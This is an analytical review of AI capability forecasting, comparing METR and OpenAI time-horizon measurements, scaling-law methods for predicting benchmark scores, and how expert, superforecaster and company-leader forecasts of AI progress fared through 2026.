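The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is weaker. His 26.7 hours was converted from Epoch AI's index rather than measured, and it is well above the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting its own January tasks. The index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark, so the conversion starts from the model's best results.

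METR and OpenAI also measure different things. METR's human times are how long a task takes someone new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would finish sooner. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee, a three-hour task at METR might be a one-hour task at OpenAI. METR mostly accepts work that passes automatic checks, and reports that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. OpenAI counts only tasks that agents finish without human help.

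The mix of tasks matters at least as much. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at monitoring training runs in 79% of cases and at writing code for running and serving models in 25%. That difference is 2.4 units of log-odds, which on METR's usual slope equals a 16-fold difference in task length. Choosing one kind of work over another could therefore move a horizon by nearly as much as the gap Naam found.

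An 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to tasks that can't be done at all, an objection Naam's addendum discusses. Suppose that 15% of assigned tasks are impossible without human help, perhaps because the request is unclear. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. With METR's slope, this makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter, although the agent is no less capable. If employees are also three times as fast as newcomers, the two adjustments together account for a factor of 15, which is most of the 33-fold gap. The 15% and the threefold difference in speed are invented, so this shows only that ordinary differences could produce such a gap.

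Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the difference between OpenAI's internal results and METR's. Naam's figures are poor evidence that METR's measurements are wrong for its own tasks, but better evidence of what an employer should expect, since real assignments include unclear requests and undocumented code. An employer who needs success four times in five should plan to hand over tasks that take minutes rather than hours, unless agents do that kind of work unusually well.

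### From 30% failure to 1%

The MIT study of written work found that failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that rate, going from 30% failure to 1% would take $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ halvings, or about 11 to 14 years. Reaching 5%, the threshold for reliable mastery, would take 2.6 halvings, or about six to seven years.

Other data give much shorter times.

| Where the pace comes from | Time for failure to halve | From 30% failure to 1% |
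|---|---|---|
| MIT study of written work | 2.2 to 2.8 years | 11 to 14 years |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, March to October 2026 | 14 to 17 months | 6 to 7 years |
| METR's doubling time with Ord's model | about 3.6 months | 1.5 years |

In Ord's model, doubling the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on a short task, so the last row uses METR's doubling time. The OpenAI row may overstate the time needed, because its tasks started with failure rates of 77% and 87%, where a steady gain in ability reduces failures slowly. At a steady 2 units of log-odds a year, the same improvement would take about two years.

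The models in the MIT study had no tools. A model that can open the relevant files, test its work and correct it should make fewer errors, so progress since August 2025, when the study's data end, may considerably shorten the estimate of 11 to 14 years. If failures in written work now halve twice as fast, the estimate falls to five and a half to seven years.

The estimate of one and a half years is harder to believe outside self-contained tasks with automatic checks. It assumes that reliability improves in step with the 50% horizon, and OpenAI's nearly flat 80% horizon is evidence against that. The measured failure rate may also have a floor. If the MIT study's human raters reject even 2% of flawless answers, no model can reach 1% failure on that measure.

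## Can the next model's skill be calculated from weaker models?

The waiting times in the last section assume that a past pace continues. Developers would like to calculate what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They can already do this for pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the formula is

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c,$$

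where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as $C$ grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this formula to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code. It had fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power, and the prediction was very accurate.

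Loss predicts individual skills poorly, though, so scores on particular tasks are harder to calculate. How far ahead researchers can calculate them depends largely on how much of the skill the weaker models already show.

### When the weaker models are at chance

If every existing model scores at chance, there is no curve to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this by fine-tuning weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning can lift a model above chance when prompting alone can't, and with more examples it works on weaker models. They measured how low a model's loss had to be to beat chance with different numbers of fine-tuning examples, then extended the trend down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

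They fitted two formulas together:

$$\text{score}=A\max(E-L,\,0)+B,\qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+m.$$

The score stays at the floor $B$ until the model's loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, then rises in a straight line. $D$ is the number of examples, and the data determine the other constants.

Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, including copies saved at many points during training. They fitted the formulas only to the 3-billion-parameter model, which was at or very near chance on all four test tasks. They then checked the predicted thresholds against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which beat chance by the end of training. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true threshold. They repeated the method without the best of the small models to see how early it would have worked.

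| Task | What the model has to do | Reach of the prediction, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school math problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions about everyday life | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is a little generous, because one prediction made from stronger models missed the 0.1 margin.

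They also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that LLaMA 2 models would take off at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), which nobody can check without a larger model trained on the same data. The distance from 70 to 325 billion parameters was only about 0.15 nats, so a margin of 0.1 nats would be quite loose for models of that size, although many of the predictions on the four test tasks were much closer.

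The method predicts when models will start to beat chance, which is roughly when an early hint will appear, but not how soon after that they will solve most problems. On GSM8K, even a score just above zero can mislead. A program that always gives the most common answer from the training problems scores 2.6%, so a fine-tuned model with that score might have learned only to give that answer.

### When they are slightly above chance

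Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, all already trained by other people, and looked for a few underlying measures that would reproduce those scores. Three measures accounted for about 97% of the variation. One of these, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

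To predict a new task, they put the three measures into the S-curve from earlier sections. Written for success rate $P$, it is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\approx \alpha+\beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3,\qquad S_j\approx\theta_j\log C+\nu_j.$$

Each task has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values, which are the same for every model. The $\theta$ and $\nu$ values describe how efficiently a model family turns computing power into ability.

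Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The test tasks included unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, which researchers had cited as examples of unpredictable emergence. Using only models that scored slightly above chance, they could often predict where scores would rise from near chance to high. Their predictions for the stronger models had much smaller errors than predictions from computing power alone. They published their formulas in May 2024, before some of the test models came out. By September the formulas had held up on 20 new models, including a Llama with 405 billion parameters. The largest Llama 2 model in the original fit had 7 billion.

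The method also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only models that scored at least 10 points lower. This is weaker evidence, because the test on each agent benchmark held out only the top one or two models.

The formula predicts a model's score on one task from the same model's scores on other tasks, so someone has to train and test the model first. To forecast the score of a model that doesn't exist yet, forecasters must also predict its general ability.

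Pimpale and colleagues measured how much error this extra step adds, using 38 models and six benchmarks. When they knew the new model's general ability, their typical error was 6.8 percentage points. They then tried to predict the best models' scores from release date or computing power alone. For some of these predictions, they first estimated the models' general ability or their Elo ratings, which are based on users' choices between two models' answers.

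| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through Elo ratings | Through general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Computing power | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |

Release date probably did well because it also captures improvements in training methods. The error estimates come from few models and short periods, some only two months long. An error of 8 points is tolerable for predicting whether a score will pass 50%, but too large to distinguish a 2% hint from a 9% one.

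### When the weaker models have solved every problem

OpenAI's advance prediction of GPT-4's coding ability had the longest reach and needed the most evidence. It used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with automatic tests, and the formula

$$-\overline{\ln p}=\alpha C^{-k},$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that solve a problem and the bar means an average over a group of problems. OpenAI fitted this to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and registered its predictions before training finished.

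Suppose a group of equally hard problems has a 2% success rate at a thousandth of the final computing power and 14% at a hundredth. The left side of the formula has then halved, from 3.9 to about 2. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, success will reach 38% at a tenth of the final computing power and 61% at the full amount. A small error in the first measurement can change this forecast a lot. If the 2% was really 1%, the same calculation gives a final success rate of 70%, and if it was really 4%, it gives 49%.

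A problem that a model never solves has no usable $p$, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every smaller model had solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose results OpenAI plotted. It was almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

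The best-known successful prediction of a skill excluded the problems on which small models showed no hint of it. OpenAI suspected the same formula would hold for those problems too, but couldn't test it.

Researchers at ByteDance later found a way to include questions with no visible trend. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, gave eight small models 100 attempts at each question and grouped questions whose success rates rose similarly. They set aside groups with no usable trend and extended a separate curve for each of the others. They then used the remaining questions to estimate the score on the whole benchmark.

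Xu and colleagues' predictions for a 70-billion-parameter model were off by an average of 1.55 points across eight benchmarks, and by 2.68 at worst. Other methods were off by up to 13 points. On one benchmark, BBH, only 53% of the questions had a usable trend, yet the prediction for the whole benchmark was off by only about half a point. But the last step of the method uses information from strong existing models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. A developer whose new model will be the strongest in the world has no comparable model to use. The predictions were also less accurate for a model with a different internal design, with an average error of 3.1 points and a worst case of 8.1.

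### Tasks that don't follow the curve

These successes come from researchers who chose suitable tasks or removed unsuitable questions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted all of them by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit the usual formula on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, bounced around or showed no trend.

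Small differences between experiments could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models were too similar in strength. The BoolQ result makes the 39% less discouraging, because some of the failures may come from testing too narrow a range of models, and a wider range could reveal a trend. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the problem. Their figure is good evidence against assuming that a task will scale smoothly, but it isn't an estimate of how often forecasts for leading models fail.

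*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Predicting the probability of the right answer isn't enough, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% will choose it if the three wrong answers have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if they have 40%, 20% and 10%.

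Loss is a better guide when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that it then tracks ability even across changes in model design. The survey by Berti and colleagues includes a counterexample in which the data differed. Researchers trained two copies of a Llama model further on Basque, one of them with some English mixed in. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text, but the copy that had seen English then gained eight points on a Basque test within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar gain. Developers usually change their data between generations, so this limitation matters when forecasting the next model's skill.

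A trend can also reverse. Scores on hindsight neglect, the betting task, fell across OpenAI's earlier models, so anyone who extended that trend would have badly underestimated GPT-4.

### When training methods improve

In the newest large study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score developers can reach with a given amount of computing power. They used results from about 7,000 models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models at any given level of pretraining compute. They then checked whether the curve still held for models released in the following months.

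On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve was within two percentage points of the expected share. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power. These figures measure how many models beat the curve, but some could have beaten it by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues also tested the curve only at levels of computing power already in their data. The study therefore supports forecasts for models of familiar sizes over the next few months, but is much weaker evidence about larger models.

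The main exception was a set of hard competition mathematics problems. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The mathematics scores went from a hint of skill to near-mastery at the same model size, so a forecast based on size would have missed nearly all of the gain. Better training methods probably explain most of it, though some models may have been trained on similar problems.

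### A forecast that has come due

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also forecast future scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. They extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings and converted the result into benchmark scores. For January 2026, their abstract gives 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one, which their introduction rounds to 55% and 85%.

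The closest result is Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% from November 2025. Unless a better score appeared in the next few weeks, the higher forecast was 4 to 6 points too high. That is decent for a forecast made eleven months ahead, but o3 had already scored 71.7% before the forecast came out, so predicting no progress would have been off by about 9 points. Trends in Elo ratings also don't account for the benchmark's faulty tasks, which make it hard to score much above 84% without having seen the answers.

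The forecast for a simple scaffold is harder to score because it applies to one particular setup with a limit of 50 messages per task. If the log-odds gap between the simple scaffold and the best one had stayed the same as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus 4.5 would have scored about 56% with the simple one, close to the forecast of 54%. But developers have since trained their models to work as agents, which probably makes them less dependent on a good scaffold. The forecast was therefore more likely too low than too high.

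Progress on Cybench, the set of security challenges, was faster than forecast. The forecast was 66% for January 2026 and 90% for the best systems around December, with a 95% interval for reaching 90% that started in April. Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran in April, at the start of that interval. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, the forecast interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

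Neither of the forecasts with a known outcome provides much evidence about early hints. Models already scored well above 10% on SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast. The next section covers how well people have forecast from weaker starting points.

### How many generations ahead?

Prediction appears to work better when weaker models show a measurable hint of the skill. OpenAI had such a hint and could predict an actual success rate for a model trained with a thousand times more computing power. Snell and colleagues, who had none, could predict only when models would start to score above chance, and only two to four times ahead in computing power. They draw the same contrast with OpenAI's result. The comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks differ and OpenAI knew exactly how it would train GPT-4.

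A single hint still isn't enough, because it doesn't show how steep the curve is. A forecaster needs results from several models of different strength, and Lourie and colleagues found tasks where those results may not fit a single curve.

These factors translate only roughly into model generations. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a factor of two to four takes 9 to 18 months, and a factor of a thousand takes about seven and a half years. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so Snell's method could not have covered the gap between them. OpenAI's could have, but only if the training method had stayed the same throughout. The mathematics scores in Zhang's data changed almost completely in under four years.

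A developer that keeps its data and methods fixed can therefore calculate a good deal about its next generation, at least for tasks its smaller models sometimes solve. For outsiders, who don't know what will change, the evidence supports forecasts about a year ahead, which covers one major generation or several of today's smaller releases. Beyond that, they can still reasonably forecast some improvement on most tasks, but not a specific score.

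None of these studies tests whether a model will succeed in 95% of attempts on fresh tasks. The little evidence from near the top of the scale suggests that the curves overestimate scores there. GPT-4 fell short of OpenAI's prediction on the easiest problems, and Opus 4.5 fell short of the higher forecast on SWE-bench Verified. Xu and colleagues also found that their predictions got worse when they assumed that a large enough model would score 100%.

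## How have forecasts built on early hints turned out?

Most AI forecasters rely on a few scores and their own judgment rather than a fitted formula. In recent years, they have mostly underestimated how fast test scores would rise. The forecasts that overestimated the pace came largely from AI company leaders and people who already expected rapid progress, and many of these were about work rather than tests.

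The best record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. About once a month, it collects forecasts from 339 experts, as well as from superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public. The FrontierMath forecasts below come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The other forecasts come from the institute's later reports, and several of the results come from Todd's October 2026 review.

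| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | close to experts | 31% | 27% | about 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | close to experts | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | close to experts | 75% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | well below 23% | 14% | well below 23% | at least 33% soon after the survey |
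| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3 h 6 min by May 2026 |

The experts' first FrontierMath forecast was reasonable. The best score they had seen was 19%, and the score at the end of 2025 was 41%, just inside the median expert's middle range of 23% to 41%. Their longer-range forecasts were much worse. The median expert gave only a 25% chance that the score would exceed 93% by the end of 2030, but the score passed 93% more than four years before then.

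Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update to the test fixed errors in 42% of the problems. If many of those errors had made correct answers count as wrong, no model could have scored 94% on the version the panel was forecasting. That would make the panel's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 less mistaken, but not its forecast for 2025, because the update came after that year had ended.

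In their written reasons, the panelists disagreed mainly about where the score was on the S-curve. One who gave a high forecast saw gains of about 5 points every couple of months and expected them to speed up as the score approached 50%. Those who gave low forecasts often thought the fastest progress was over. One of them, a mathematician, doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics.

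LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, is the only one of the three that began with an early hint. A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the hard section had 15 problems and the best models had each solved one (6.7%). The surveyed experts expected 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025.

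But that was only five problems. Two equally good models would split six successes five to one, or more unevenly, about a sixth of the time. The commenter adds that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025, perhaps on a different set of problems, since the benchmark's questions change. The experts' forecast was too low by either score, but a test this small gives little indication of how far off it was.

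The 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the experts forecast that it would rise to 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's old long-run estimate. A doubling time of 131 days, which METR had found for models since 2023, would have given a forecast of 5.8 hours. Todd, who is also on the panel, forecast 6 hours and thinks that is on track.

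Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that experts did a little better. The gap between superforecasters and experts is small in these results, and on time horizons superforecasters expect faster progress than experts do. Superforecasters expect models to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

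### Forecasting from 2%

A December 2024 survey comes closer to testing how people use an early hint, because the best FrontierMath score at the time was 2%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the 421 participants' forecasts with the results. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was much more optimistic about AI than the general public.

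| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

Most participants in the seemingly excellent FrontierMath forecast had more to go on than the early 2% score. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. Rankings in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* imply that 275 of the 413 participants answered after that announcement. The 138 who answered earlier forecast much too low. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3 had passed their median forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over.

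Forecasts made from a starting score of 2% were therefore much too low, while those made from 24% were about right. The two groups of forecasters differed in other ways, but they answered the same question within weeks of each other. The second group had also learned from the o3 result that a new training method worked on hard mathematics, which mattered more than the extra points alone.

Ajeya Cotra made her forecasts about a week before the o3 announcement and came third overall. In her review for Planned Obsolescence, she says she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated it on FrontierMath, the one that started with an early hint of skill.

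### Open mathematics problems

Forecasters were furthest off on research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

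Few others forecast this well. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy."

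Some optimists were wrong too. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast as false. It missed by about nine months, a much smaller error than 28 years, though a scorer who only checks deadlines would count it as a failure.

None of these people had an early hint to work from, because no model had solved a Millennium problem. The researchers seem to have treated the lack of a hint as evidence that the skill was decades away, and this is the most serious example of that mistake so far.

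Forecasters had more warning of AI's progress in school-level contests, but still underestimated it. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across this question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

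### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. Epoch AI puts the old pace, for models without reasoning, at 6 points a year on its capabilities index, and the new pace, for models with reasoning, at 14. A forecast halfway between them would have been 10 points a year, about 30% too low. The LEAP panel seems to have been even more cautious with its seven-month doubling time for time horizons.

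His second reason applies to early hints. He hadn't fully allowed for the S-curve, so he underrated small gains at the bottom of the scale, such as a rise from 2% to 4%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

Simple calculations would have helped forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the algorithm either. These results cover all 38 questions with known answers, including many about climate and weapons where little changed, so they may overstate how well extending trends works for AI. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, which suggests that they weren't simply cautious about everything.

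Forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On an example question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and conflicting that no answer could fall within more than half of them. He found similar overconfidence on the other questions.

Cotra raised her forecast for 2026 within two months of making it. On January 14, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. This already allowed for some acceleration, since the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. By March 5, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours.

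No model had reached 24 hours yet, but Cotra raised her forecast because ten months remained. Starting from 12 hours in February, a seven-month doubling time gives about 32 hours by December, and a 131-day doubling time gives nearly 60. But the lower bound of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and starting there gives only 14 and 26 hours. Cotra was probably right to raise her forecast, though the measurement that prompted the change was noisy.

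### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organization Redwood Research thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In that scenario, by August models might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours, solve most of SWE-bench Verified, and score perhaps 75–80% on Cybench. GPT-5 came out in August with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

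Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 the year before. But Greenblatt had expected somewhat more progress, and lowered the estimated chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

Opus 4.6 reached the eight-hour mark in February 2026, about six months later than in the fast case. Greenblatt may also have overcorrected in the August post, which forecast a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. By November 2026 the reported figure was 110 days. The case for very fast progress had failed if judged on August 2025 alone, but a forecaster who then went back to a much slower trend would have been wrong again within months.

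*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made more detailed predictions. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that the quantities they had forecast for 2025 were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July 2026, they raised this to about 75%. A year of predicted progress takes about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%.

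The average covers some very different results:

- They predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about \$20 billion, slightly ahead of the \$18 billion they had predicted, but its market valuation rose more slowly than predicted.
- The speed-up of AI research fell behind, mainly because they now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed.
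- The 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of their intended forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario. They got 65% for 2025 by averaging over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. Either way, the scenario was too fast by months, whereas the LEAP experts were too slow by years on FrontierMath. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

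Nearly everyone who forecast fast progress overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The median forecast in the December 2024 survey was 88%, and Cotra's forecast was also too high. Epoch AI suggested that forecasters expected the benchmark to saturate soon because scores were already on the steep part of the S-curve. That expectation was reasonable, but the benchmark's faulty tasks help explain why progress slowed in the low 80s.

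### What company leaders said

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the 90% claim as a miss, along with Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

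Amodei's claim is hard to grade because he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. jessicata calls it false "in the relevant sense," and readers of that post disagree over whether Amodei meant lines of code. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the share of lines is a poor measure. In autumn 2025, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers kept, but some of those engineers estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. A forecast about code could therefore come nearly true without the change in output that people took it to imply.

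Only one of the five claims settled in the ledger came true, the prediction of an olympiad gold medal. That 20% isn't a fair estimate of how often people who make such predictions are right, because the ledger selects for the most attention-grabbing ones. jessicata found that most of the evaluated predictions for 2025 were too optimistic, and noted a similar bias, since people who expect little to happen rarely make memorable predictions about the next year.

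Todd judges the leaders less harshly, finding their forecasts only a little too optimistic. He says that someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well. His view is compatible with the ledger's verdicts, because a claim that comes true a year late is recorded there as a miss, though Todd would consider it a modest timing error. A company that hires or fires people based on a six-month promise has more reason to use the ledger's standard.

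Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is still unresolved. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. That August, its co-founder Jack Clark still thought such a system would be "buildable end of 2026," as *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* reports.

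To test the forecast early, Redwood Research worked out intermediate milestones. By September 2026, agents would have to succeed in most attempts at engineering tasks inside an AI company that take a person many months. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing most tasks of four to eight hours. Progress on ordinary assignments was far behind that schedule, though Anthropic's results could differ from OpenAI's and a sudden breakthrough could still make the forecast come true. Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6% chance.

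### Do the errors depend on the subject?

A common view is that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effects at work. The record supports this only in part.

| Subject | Forecasts that were too low | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | LEAP on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro; the 2022 tournament | SWE-bench Verified in the 2024 survey and *AI 2027* |
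| Revenue and use | AI companies' revenue; share of working hours with AI help | OpenAI's valuation in *AI 2027* |
| Whole jobs | – | 90% of code; agents in the workforce |
| Politics and opinion | – | public concern about AI in the 2024 survey |

Revenue is the clearest exception. Participants in the 2024 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of \$16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was \$30.4 billion. The starting figure they saw was out of date, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about \$19 billion. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach \$90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed \$100 billion by July.

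Most LEAP panelists underestimated the share of working hours that AI would assist with, but they may have overestimated how fast that share would grow. Todd reports that most expected 4% at the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. The organizers had told them that the starting level was 2%, so they expected use to double in a little over a year. A newer version of the underlying study raised the starting level to 4.1%. If the 5.7% figure uses the revised method, use grew by about 40%.

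Leaders' claims about whole jobs turned out too optimistic. In 2016, for example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one.

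Cotra's ten task forecasts for 2026 offer a cleaner comparison, because she made them all on the same day and in the same format. In each of five fields, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she put at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of August 13.

AI was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts in mathematics. Several systems got a perfect score at the 2026 olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though people disagreed about whether it could write a publishable paper about them. Games were a bit ahead, and video was roughly on track. She also put logistics roughly on track, but AI had not clearly managed even the easier task, organizing a child's birthday party. It was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests, a task she thinks would expose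 agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgment.

Overall, she thinks the milestones arrived 30% to 50% sooner than she predicted. She warns that she picked tasks that were easy to describe, which tend to be easier for AI, and that she relied heavily on two AI models for the scoring. Even so, the spread from mathematics to weddings matches the pattern in METR's judgment tasks and OpenAI's internal work, where models do best when a result is easy to check.

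Forecasts about society have been the least accurate. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, written step-by-step reasoning and agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* forecast that China would centralize its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete.

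The direction of forecasters' errors depends on the subject. They underestimated growth in AI's sales and use as well as its test scores, so the errors don't divide simply between tests and work. The overestimates were mostly claims that AI would do a whole job without help, which requires something much closer to reliable mastery.

### Warnings before a dangerous skill

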